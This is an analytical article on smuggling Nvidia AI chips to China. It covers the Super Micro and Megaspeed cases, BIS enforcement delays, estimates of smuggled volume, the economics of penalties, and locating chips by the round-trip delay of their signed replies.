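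Super Micro's own compliance staff had become suspicious early. After sales to Company-1 rose to nearly $100 million in a single quarter, they paused shipments in October 2024 and ordered an audit, then briefly paused shipments again in April 2025. Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked to get such holds lifted. According to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the indictment also accuses Chang of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it appear Company-1 had enough data-centre space.

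For another company audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with thousands of "dummy" servers, physical replicas that did not work. Bloomberg reports that Company-1 also paid for off-site entertainment for one of the auditors during the visit. A few days later, BIS asked Super Micro to stop all shipments to Company-1.

BIS made its own inspection in December 2025, about seven months after the $510 million worth of servers had allegedly gone to China. Prosecutors say that Sun and a broker unpacked some of the same replicas beforehand, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes, and packed the replicas in Super Micro's packaging. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* says the stickers came from genuine machines. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. During the inspection, one of the defendants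 allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

In *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (2026), Super Micro's chief executive wrote that the scheme had deceived federal authorities as well as the company's compliance team. BIS had asked for the halt to shipments four months before its inspection, which suggests that it was not entirely deceived. But the conspirators could reuse the replicas once they had made them, so even short notice of a visit would have given them time to prepare.

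Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, which The Indian Express lists as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. His plea does not prove the charges against Liaw and Chang or the accusations against OBON and Alibaba. Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that a judge will sentence Sun in September 2027, that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro.

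### Where would OBON have put the servers?

US officials argue that Nvidia should have noticed a problem without visiting any warehouse. They say OBON needed about 100 megawatts of data-centre space to run what it bought and did not have it, according to Engadget's summary of Bloomberg reporting. All of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation.

The officials' estimate is plausible. $2.5 billion would buy 5,000 eight-chip servers at $500,000 each. If each server drew as much power as a DGX H100, together they would need 51 megawatts. Servers with the newer B200 chips draw about 14 kilowatts each, for a total of around 70 megawatts, and cooling would add more. Even 51 megawatts would have made OBON one of the largest operators in the country.

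Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country was "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared". It said companies can borrow against servers, which helps them obtain data-centre space. A new company may well order hardware before its building is ready, so not having space when it places the order does not prove diversion. That explanation weakens with each further order, because servers lose value while they sit unused and a lender would want to know when they will start earning money.

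If prosecutors are right, someone expected Super Micro to want evidence of data-centre space and supplied it with forged leases. The company's compliance staff therefore had paper evidence of the space, and checking it would have meant calling the landlords or visiting the sites. Nvidia was one step further from the buyer, but it knew roughly how much hardware was going to the whole region. Daniel Remler, a former head of AI policy at the State Department, said he had never received a straight answer about how Southeast Asia could use so many chips without serving customers in China. Some of those customers rent computing power in the region, as the rules have generally allowed, so regional totals alone cannot identify a smuggler. Comparing one buyer's orders with its electricity supply is a more specific check.

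### What an inspection can establish

An inspection provides better evidence of a violation than of compliance. If an officer finds no servers at the declared address, the buyer has to explain where they are. But racks of correctly labeled machines may be the exported servers, replicas or equipment borrowed for the day.

To tell these apart, the officer first needs a list of what should be there. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the buyer provide one before the visit, with serial numbers, a plan of the racks and the names of the staff who will be present. The officer should check those people's credentials, look for signs of tampering on the labels and test whether the equipment works. Even without a list, an officer who knows that a buyer has ordered thousands of chips can see that a small office could not hold them.

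Testing the equipment is the most useful of these measures against replicas, because a dummy server with a genuine label still cannot run a program. A working chip can also prove its identity with its built-in cryptographic key, which makes a forged serial number much less useful. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening with the labels first, then confirming with the key.

The inspector would only have to test a sample of the machines. If a tenth of 1,000 servers were replicas, a random sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one. If all were replicas, one test would be enough. The inspector has to choose the machines, since a dishonest host would offer the genuine ones. Servers in a warehouse have no power, so the inspector would have to insist on unpacking and running a few, or return once they were in a data centre.

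A careful inspection of this kind can show that particular chips were in a given place on a given day, but not who uses them over the internet or whether the owner sells them afterwards. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective but would reserve them for high-risk exports because of the labour involved. They would use cheaper methods, such as video inspections and requests to send back a chip, to cover more of the rest.

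## From investigation to penalty, and how much smuggling is caught

Before BIS can punish anyone over servers that an inspector finds missing, its agents have to establish who bought them, who knew where they were going and which shipments broke the rules. Agents often start with the supplier, because BIS can ask a manufacturer for records of everything it sold to the suspect, directly or through resellers. They may then visit the buyer and interview its managers.

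After that BIS can take one or more of three steps, each with its own standard of proof. It can propose the buyer for the Entity List, which requires only a reasonable belief, not proof. It can impose a civil penalty, usually through a settlement. Or it can refer the case to the Justice Department, which must convince a jury that the defendant broke the law wilfully. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew about a violation, but is reportedly reluctant to do so, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS.

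These steps can interfere with each other. A company learns from a public listing that it is under suspicion, while prosecutors may prefer to gather evidence quietly. For example, a criminal investigation took over in the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed began in 2023 and bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware, much of it for data centres in Malaysia. Its customers included Chinese companies such as Alibaba. Renting computing power to them was generally lawful, so investigators had to find out whether Megaspeed had also sent chips to China.

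BIS opened its investigation in 2024, after it found suspicious activity while monitoring chip sales. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) reconstructs the next steps from a joint statement that the Commerce and Justice departments issued on 16 November 2026. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments announced no charges.

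A records request is useful only if the response is accurate. Bloomberg reported that the sales figures Nvidia disclosed to the government were about 50,000 chips too low, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026).

The handover to the Justice Department was unusual. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the BIS investigators to ask for a meeting, saying Under Secretary Kessler had authorised the contact. The investigators declined, and some worried that Nvidia's involvement could compromise the case. The Justice Department later asked BIS to suspend its work and transfer the case. NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*, which summarises reporting by The New York Times, adds that BIS had spent months on the case and could itself have restricted Megaspeed's access to American technology. There is no evidence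 that Kessler told investigators to share information or change their findings, and the reporting does not show that Nvidia's email caused the transfer.

Meanwhile, Megaspeed kept receiving chips. In November 2025 alone, it received at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, worth roughly $787 million, according to Malaysian trade records that Bloomberg found. Nvidia says it had stopped all sales and shipments to the company five months earlier. It is unclear from the records who supplied these processors, but an Entity List entry would have restricted every seller, not only Nvidia.

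BIS added Megaspeed to the list on 23 November 2026, at least 22 months after opening the investigation and about 17 months after the visit to Singapore. It also listed six companies linked to Megaspeed. According to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), one newly listed company is Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary that had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian business. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted controlled chips and plans to challenge the listing.

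Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, argues that the listing will have little effect. BIS left out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends a listing to more foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees about the most advanced chips, because a separate worldwide rule already covers them. Shipments to Malaysia and Singapore have also needed a licence since 19 November, and because of the listing, BIS will presume that it should refuse Megaspeed one.

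### The argument over the delay

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of War and the US Trade Representative had favoured listing Megaspeed "for months, but Commerce has the pen", according to CBS News' *Lutnick agrees to testify as Bessent blames him*. Singapore was also dissatisfied. Its authorities held the passport of Megaspeed's chief executive for eight months while they sought American help in tracing servers, and two people familiar with the case described Washington's cooperation as limited, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026).

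The two departments present the investigation as a success. They credit BIS with identifying the suspicious activity and promise to prosecute any crimes. A Commerce official says the bureau followed the regulations. Attorney General Todd Blanche described the disagreement over the listing as ordinary deliberation between agencies, according to RadarOnline's *Todd Blanche Says He Would 'Never Investigate' Howard Lutnick Over Delayed Action* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says inspections by Nvidia and by American and Malaysian authorities found no violations.

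The departments have not argued publicly that a listing would have harmed the criminal case, though this would be the most natural defence. That defence would have been fairly weak by the summer of 2025, because Megaspeed already knew it was under suspicion after agents interviewed its chief executive and Nvidia cut it off. A lack of evidence could also explain the delay, but the departments have not said what changed before they listed the company, ten days after Bessent complained in public.

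The delay was part of a wider pause. BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, and The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that BIS had held off listing the AI company DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT, among others. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* cites four people familiar with BIS's enforcement arm, who said that dozens of investigations into Nvidia chips had almost stopped in 2025. One put the number at 50 or 60. They blamed Lutnick and Kessler, and said that frustrated investigators had begun taking cases to the FBI, including the one against the men associated with Super Micro. Lutnick's spokesman called allegations of interference "completely false".

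The sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check how many cases stopped or why. But in the Megaspeed case, BIS had already investigated the company and other departments supported the listing, so only a decision by senior officials remained. Hiring more agents with the larger budget that BIS has requested would not have made them decide sooner.

### How long cases take

Even without such a dispute, charges can come years after the chips have gone. The Department of Justice alleges that Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English began conspiring in May 2023 to send servers to China through Thailand. English allegedly ordered 750 servers that October, using the name of a Thai company. Prosecutors announced the charges on 25 March 2026, 29 months after the order.

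Lui allegedly made the shipments in 2023 and 2024, and agents arrested him in October 2026. By then the H100, one of the chips he is accused of exporting, had been on the market for four years. The owner of a smuggled chip may be able to use it for most of its useful life before anyone in the supply chain appears in court.

The Super Micro case has moved faster. Prosecutors brought charges about ten months after the shipments of spring 2025, but Ting-Wei Sun's sentencing is not due until September 2027. Operation Gatekeeper was quicker still, with Alan Hao Hsu pleading guilty a year after his first shipment. In that case agents had the goods and cooperating witnesses in the United States, so they depended less on records from Malaysia or Thailand.

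### Fines on companies that can pay

Kessler told Congress that BIS imposed $16 million in penalties in 2024 and $324 million in 2025. He also said that by July 2026 the year's administrative penalties were double those of 2025. The figures depend heavily on a few settlements. The chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over illegally transshipped manufacturing equipment, nearly 16 times the total for 2024. Cadence's penalty was $95 million and Bosch's was $36 million.

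None of the three settlements was for smuggling AI chips, and none involved a shell company. All three firms need to keep trading with American companies, so they have a strong reason to negotiate with BIS and pay. The owners of a shell company can move the money abroad and close the company before BIS proposes a penalty. Large settlements therefore show that BIS can investigate a company that keeps records and wants to stay in business, but they are almost no evidence that it can punish one that keeps no records and is willing to close.

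The fines could still affect shell companies indirectly, because a server builder that fears a penalty like Cadence's may question new customers more closely. In 2024, Senate investigators recommended that BIS charge companies with "knowing" violations when they fail to look into clear warning signs and diversion follows. Such a charge against a major seller of AI servers would be a stronger warning to the industry than a fine over equipment or software. Prosecutors have not yet charged Super Micro, and Blanche says Nvidia is not a target.

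Criminal cases do more to reach the people behind shell companies. The departments say they have charged 17 defendants under the Trump administration in six investigations into smuggled semiconductors. The maximum sentences are 20 years for each violation of the export control law, 10 for each smuggling count and 20 for each money laundering count, according to the Department of Justice. Lui, who faces one count of each type, could in theory receive 50 years. Sentences are usually far below the maximum, and the United States can imprison only people it can arrest or extradite.

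### Two estimates of what gets through

The number of prosecutions is a poor guide to how much smuggling goes undetected. BIS publishes no estimate, so researchers have tried to extrapolate from known cases and from the Chinese market.

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. In October 2023, they had given even odds that the 2024 figure would exceed 12,500. They raised their estimate after several news organisations reported large-scale smuggling, including one broker's order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million.

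They also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 offers of servers containing controlled chips and 75 offers of single cards. On one site, some sellers gave the size of their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. If all the listings matched these averages, the total stock would be about 98,000 chips. They treat this only as evidence that a market exists, because some listings were probably fake or for counterfeit goods, and two sellers could be advertising the same servers. But the largest sales probably never appear on such sites.

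*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, covers 2024 and 2025 and estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip. Epoch uses this unit because a newer B200 chip can do the work of more than two H100s. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing capacity in China. These figures exclude Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad.

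Epoch's comparison of the two estimates gives these figures, with the low and high ends marking a 90% range:

| Estimate | Period | Low end | Median | High end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, chips | 2024 | 17,000 | 136,000 | 772,000 |
| Epoch AI, chips | 2024 | 66,000 | 169,000 | 440,000 |
| Epoch AI, chips | 2024–2025 | 211,000 | 466,000 | 1,086,000 |
| Epoch AI, H100-equivalents | 2024–2025 | 294,000 | 663,000 | 1,593,000 |

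Epoch's and CNAS's medians for 2024 are close, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because Epoch borrowed part of CNAS's model and both groups rely on many of the same news reports.

### Why the ranges are so wide

CNAS estimates the total by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 distributors, some of which sold a few dozen chips a month while others handled thousands at a time. Epoch uses the same method and assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. If 75 sellers sold 1,500 chips each, the total would be about 110,000, and if they sold 5,000 each, it would be 375,000. Most of the uncertainty in the total therefore comes from uncertainty about how many chips a typical seller sells.

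Epoch combines this resale estimate with a second one, based on chips that have gone missing from the legal supply chain. It compiled allegations from indictments and the press, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced the total to account for allegations that may be wrong and increased it to account for undiscovered smuggling.

Epoch's estimate of total smuggling depends most on the share assumed to have been detected, as a simplified version of the calculation shows. Epoch counts about 141,000 H100-equivalents for the Super Micro case, 111,000 for Megaspeed and 30,000 for everything else. It assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro hardware reached China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. Taking the middle of both ranges and subtracting a fifth of the resulting total for inaccurate reporting leaves about 153,000. If investigators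 and journalists have detected 25% of all smuggling, the true total is four times that, or about 610,000. If the share is only 10%, the total is 1.5 million, and if it is 80%, the total is 190,000.

Epoch's full simulation of this side gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate alone accounts for nearly all of the range's width. Epoch chose a median detection rate of about 25%, drawing partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. (It gives the upper end of its range for the rate as 80% in one place and 60% in another.) Like chip smuggling, those offences leave financial records, but nobody has measured the detection rate for AI chips. Measuring it would narrow the estimate more than several new indictments would.

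Megaspeed is the other weak point in the estimate. Bloomberg found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch treats the remaining 50,000 as possibly diverted, but they could be in storage or at places Nvidia did not visit. Without Megaspeed, the result of the simplified calculation falls from 610,000 to about 430,000.

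Trade statistics offer a partial check that does not rely on reporters or prosecutors. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap would buy 100,000 chips at $32,000 each. Importers have little reason to hide servers from Chinese customs, because selling controlled chips is legal in China. However, the two countries may classify goods differently, or China may record Malaysia as the origin of servers that arrived through another country. The gap is consistent with smuggling on the scale of the estimates, but it covers only one route and does not identify specific chips.

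### Nvidia's change of position

Nvidia long disputed that smuggling was a serious problem. In December 2025 it said it did not see widespread smuggling, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify*. On 1 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told House lawmakers in private that some of the company's chips had gone to China. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*).

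Huang did not give a number, so his admission does not help to choose between the estimates. He attributed the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer" and denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export law. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he said that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating it, and that Teter had put Megaspeed on the no-sell list after Nvidia could not carry out some inspections. That account is hard to reconcile with Megaspeed's claim that the inspections cleared it.

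Members of Congress who questioned Teter concluded that nobody at Nvidia had really been in charge of export compliance. Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026) reports that Representative Gregory Meeks said Huang had named Teter as the person responsible and Teter had denied it. Nvidia says it has a team devoted to keeping its technology from bad actors and recently formed an export control committee. If Meeks is right, Nvidia's earlier statements that it saw little smuggling are weak evidence, because the company may not have looked very hard.

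### Charged, delivered and recovered

Comparing the charged cases with the estimates requires converting dollars into chips, and the result depends on the price per chip. The 27 servers in Lui's purchase order cost about $7.6 million, or $35,000 per chip if each server held eight. At that price, $300 million buys about 8,500 chips. For the Super Micro case, Epoch assumes about $31,000 per chip, so $2.5 billion buys 80,000 chips. At $500,000 per server, or $62,500 per chip, it buys only 40,000. Epoch's figure of 80,000 may be too high, because newer servers cost more and Epoch assumes that half of the chips were B200s.

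| Case | Hardware named | Chips that may have reached China |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million allegedly sent to China in spring 2025 | 8,000 to 80,000 |
| Lui | More than $300 million | About 8,500 |
| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million, including attempts | 1,800 to 7,000 |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s exported; other shipments stopped | 400 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | $170 million order for 750 servers, 600 of them controlled | None, according to Nvidia |

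The lowest figure for Super Micro counts only the $510 million and uses the higher price. The lowest for Operation Gatekeeper is the number of chips that Epoch, citing Hsu's plea deal, believes arrived. Together, the charges in the five cases cover between 19,000 and 96,000 chips, or 4% to 21% of Epoch's median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips. This comparison is rough, partly because some of Lui's alleged shipments date from 2023.

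Most of the chips in that fifth are probably still in China. An indictment usually describes hardware that left months or years earlier, and US agents cannot seize it from a Chinese data centre. Operation Gatekeeper is an exception because BIS intercepted part of the hardware in American warehouses. The authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash, according to MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025). That is about a third of the $160 million in the case. If all of it were hardware, at about $23,000 per chip, it would be some 2,200 chips, or 0.5% of Epoch's median.

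### Does smuggling pay?

A fine deters a smuggler who cares only about money if the amount, multiplied by the chance of paying it, exceeds the profit. Epoch estimates that smuggled chips resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, though the margin varies. Hardware that cost about $50 million sold for $103 million in one case, and $180 million of hardware sold for $230 million in another.

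Suppose the organisers of a scheme buy $100 million of servers and resell them for $150 million, making $50 million before paying for transport, storage and false documents. The law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction, which here is $200 million. Grunewald and Fist estimate that several cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million.

| Chance of a penalty | Amount collected | Expected penalty | Expected profit |
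|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $200 million | $50 million | None |
| 10% | $200 million | $20 million | $30 million |
| 10% | $1 million | $0.1 million | $49.9 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $1 million | $49 million |

An established company with $200 million to lose should stay out of such a scheme if it expects BIS to punish one in four of them. Epoch's median detection rate is also one in four, but detection does not always lead to a penalty. Epoch counts Megaspeed as detected, for example, although nobody has fined or charged it. The chance of a penalty at that detection rate is therefore below 25%, and BIS seldom demands the maximum penalty.

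The chance of being caught hardly matters for a shell company. If BIS can collect only $1 million from the company, the organisers would still make $49 million even if BIS caught them every time. Raising the maximum fine would not change this, because the company could not pay it.

People who run the US side of a smuggling operation also have to weigh the risk of prison. Someone who expects a 10% chance of five years in prison, and would need $1 million to accept each of those years, should demand at least $500,000 to take part. The organisers can afford that out of a profit of $50 million, but they would have to find someone willing to take the risk. Organisers who stay in China face little danger of arrest, because China has no extradition treaty with the United States.

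Seizures hurt a shell company's backers much more than fines, because they have already paid for the hardware. The backers lose their $100 million if the authorities seize the servers before resale, and gain $50 million otherwise. Smuggling therefore stops being profitable once the authorities intercept a third of shipments, however few assets the shell has. With a resale margin of 28%, as in the $180 million deal, the threshold is only 22%. The share recovered in Operation Gatekeeper was in this range, but the share of all smuggled chips recovered appears to be far smaller. To raise it, BIS would have to learn about many more shipments while the chips were still within its reach, as it did when a warehouse company in New Jersey came forward.

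## Locating a chip by the delay of its replies

BIS can visit only a small share of the places where AI chips are supposed to be. But once a chip is running and online, a computer elsewhere can send it a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that companies already use this technique to check which country their data is stored in. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, worked out how it could apply to export controls.

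### Challenge, signature and clock

A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a fresh random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with a secret cryptographic key that its manufacturer stored inside it and returns the signature. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against a certificate from the manufacturer. This proof of the chip's identity is called attestation.

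Because the number is new each time, a recording of an earlier reply is useless. The signature ties the reply to one chip. Suppose a smuggler leaves an ordinary computer in Singapore and moves the AI chip to Shenzhen. The computer could answer a landmark in Singapore almost at once, but it couldn't sign the answer. If it forwarded the challenge to Shenzhen, the signals would travel about 2,600 km each way, and the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds in optical fibre.

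Most AI chips cannot run this exchange alone, so the server's conventional processor relays the messages. An unsigned design paper, which shares the title *Location Verification for AI Chips* with the IAPS paper, specifies that this processor should only relay signed messages and must not be able to copy the key. The landmark does the timing, so a false clock in the owner's server does not affect the result. The design paper also suggests that the landmark take about 20 measurements in a row and keep the fastest, because it includes the least waiting.

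### From milliseconds to kilometres

Let *d* be the distance between the landmark and the chip, *v* the speed of the signal, *T* the round-trip time and *p* the time the chip needs to process the challenge. The signal covers the distance twice, so it spends at least 2*d*/*v* travelling. The time left after processing, *T* − *p*, cannot be shorter than that. Therefore:

*d* ≤ *v* × (*T* − *p*) / 2

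Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 km in a vacuum. Each millisecond of round-trip time, excluding processing time, allows a distance of up to 100 km in fibre or 150 km in a vacuum.

The landmark should subtract only the shortest time in which the chip could sign. If it subtracted a full millisecond and the chip needed half of one, the calculated limit would be 50 km too short at fibre speed. Subtracting nothing is always safe but makes the limit less precise. The examples below subtract nothing.

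### Singapore and Hanoi

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a signed reply 2 milliseconds after sending a request. The chip must be within 200 km if the signal travelled through fibre, and within 300 km even if it travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. The nearest point of mainland China is about 2,200 km away, so the chip cannot be there. But it could be in Malaysia or Indonesia, because parts of both countries are within that range. The reply would not reveal that a company with a licence for Singapore had moved its servers across the strait to Johor.

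The same reply is much less useful in northern Vietnam. Hanoi is about 140 km from the Chinese border, so the area within 200 to 300 km of a landmark there includes Chinese territory. The chip could be in an approved Vietnamese data centre or in a Chinese border town. The table shows how quickly a chip must reply to a landmark in each city for the delay to rule out the nearest restricted country. The Seoul figures come from an online post, *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*.

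| Landmark | Nearest restricted territory | Time limit at fibre speed | Time limit at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Mainland China, 2,200 km | 22 ms | 14.7 ms |
| Bangkok | China, 830 km | 8.3 ms | 5.5 ms |
| Hanoi | China, 140 km | 1.4 ms | 0.9 ms |
| Seoul | North Korea, 38 km | 0.38 ms | 0.25 ms |

Adding landmarks does not solve the problem at a border. If a data centre is 20 km from China, cable detours, network equipment and signing can add at most 0.2 milliseconds in total, assuming the signal travels at fibre speed, before the reply no longer rules out China. Moving the landmark further from the border allows a longer reply time, but the signal then needs at least that much extra time to travel to the data centre and back. According to the online post, signing should take less than a millisecond, but that could still be several times the allowance.

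The method therefore works better for some smuggling routes than others. Malaysia, Singapore and most of Thailand, which appear repeatedly in the court cases, are far enough from China for a chip there to pass the test over an ordinary internet connection.

### Why a slow reply proves nothing

A reply cannot arrive sooner than light could travel to the chip and back, but many things can delay it. The route of internet traffic depends on where cables run and on commercial agreements between networks, so it can be much longer than the direct distance. In one example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York travelled 11,050 km through Stockholm and Munich, although the direct distance is about 7,500 km.

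Average round-trip times can be even more misleading. IAPS gives about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai and 349 between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away. At fibre speed, a signal could travel 35,600 km each way in 356 milliseconds. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a chip with that delay could be anywhere.

The think tank also gives an example using real internet measurements. A chip in Tokyo replies to a landmark in Osaka after 9.3 milliseconds, which puts it within 933 km of the landmark and so outside China. If a smuggler moves the chip to Shanghai, the reply takes 48.5 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 4,848 km, a range that includes both Japan and much of China. The owner has then not proved that the chip is outside China, but the delay doesn't show that it is in Shanghai, because a chip in Tokyo with a poor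 connection could reply just as slowly.

Even the Tokyo result depends on the assumed signal speed. At vacuum speed, a delay of 9.3 milliseconds allows a distance of 1,400 km, which reaches north-eastern China, so a chip in its declared location would fail the check. After experiments with real delays, IAPS thought that such failures might occur in more than half of cases at vacuum speed. Assuming fibre speed produces fewer false alarms, but relies on the owner having no faster link. A landmark in Tokyo would be better, because the distance would be short enough to allow the stricter assumption of vacuum speed.

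IAPS recommends a fixed time limit for each location. A chip that replies within the limit passes, and a slower one gets further scrutiny. This puts the burden on the owner to show that the chip is nearby, so an owner who deliberately slows the replies gains little. *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Mulligan, 2025) notes that a very wide range of possible locations could itself be grounds for suspicion.

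### Combining several landmarks

Each landmark's measurement gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be inside all of these circles. If landmarks in Bangkok and Singapore both receive fairly quick replies, the chip must be in the area where their circles overlap. Landmarks on different sides of a data centre narrow that area most.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) tested this on rented machines. For one with an Nvidia B200 chip, the researchers used 169 devices from RIPE Atlas, a public network for measuring internet connections. They discarded one device because its time was physically impossible for its registered location. The shortest delay among the others was 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the machine within 79 km of that device. Together, the 168 devices placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out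 all 11 false locations they tried.

Results were less precise where fewer landmarks were nearby. Alpay and Alpay placed a machine with an older V100 chip within 270 km of its declared site. For a machine in Sofia, they measured in the other direction, from the machine to 48 landmarks, and got times for 30. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. The test ruled out New York and Singapore but not Reykjavik.

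The B200 result is encouraging, but the test did not cover the whole method. The devices timed their connection to the machine, and the chip did not sign those replies. To identify the chip, Alpay and Alpay used a separate "fingerprint", a pattern in how long different parts of the chip take to reach its memory. The fingerprint could help with chips that offer no attestation. However, they compared only different models, and they rely on earlier research for the claim that two chips of the same model can be told apart.

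Other methods estimate the chip's most likely location instead of setting a firm limit on its distance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining the probable distances from several landmarks into one estimate. The unsigned design paper proposes that the landmarks first time one another to learn how delay relates to distance on real networks. The maximum distance for each delay is then set so that about 95% of these measurements fall below it. This gives a smaller area, but about one measurement in 20 comes from further away than the maximum.

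According to the design paper, academic studies have achieved accuracy of around 100 km with 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which side of the Vietnamese border it is on.

### The H100 prototype

Avellar and Grunewald report that a basic prototype exists for Nvidia's H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that the demonstration used servers from Google's cloud service. Dorsey (2026) writes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that the method can achieve country-level precision without hardware changes. None of the three gives the prototype's response times, its errors or the number of chips tested. The prototype is evidence that an H100 can take part in such a check, but it does not show how accurately landmarks could locate thousands of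 H100s in working data centres.

### Nvidia's fleet software

By December 2025 Nvidia had privately demonstrated its own location software. A Reuters story, *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*, describes it as optional software that would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official said it was about as accurate as other internet-based services. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the confidential computing capabilities*, the software was to support Blackwell chips first because they have better security features than earlier generations.

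Nvidia publicly presented the software as a tool for managing data centres. In its announcement, the company described a service that customers would choose to install and said its chips contained no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* noted that the company had not formally confirmed that it could locate a chip.

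The service, Fleet Intelligence, is now generally available and free to owners and operators of Nvidia's data-centre chips. Nvidia says a small program on each server collects data on power, temperature, use, errors and network connections, and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Customers see the results on a dashboard. The program is open source, so customers can check what it collects, and Nvidia says it cannot change the server's settings. Neither announcement mentions access for BIS.

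Fleet Intelligence also uses attestation to check that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. This provides the proof of identity that the method requires, but Nvidia's description of the released product does not mention the other half, timing replies to estimate location. The dashboard can group servers enrolled at the same site, but grouping them does not verify where they are.

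Fleet Intelligence attests only Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. It can monitor Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, but does not attest them, even though the prototype used an H100. The chips in Operation Gatekeeper were mostly H100s and H200s. The A100s in the Janford case are older, and the service does not support them at all. A smuggler with newer chips can choose not to install the software.

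Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, told Mulligan that a location check would not reveal what a chip was doing or exactly where it was. The operator would still learn the chip's identity and approximate location. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more private version for future chips with stronger security hardware. The chip would measure its own distance from the landmarks and report only that it was in an allowed area.

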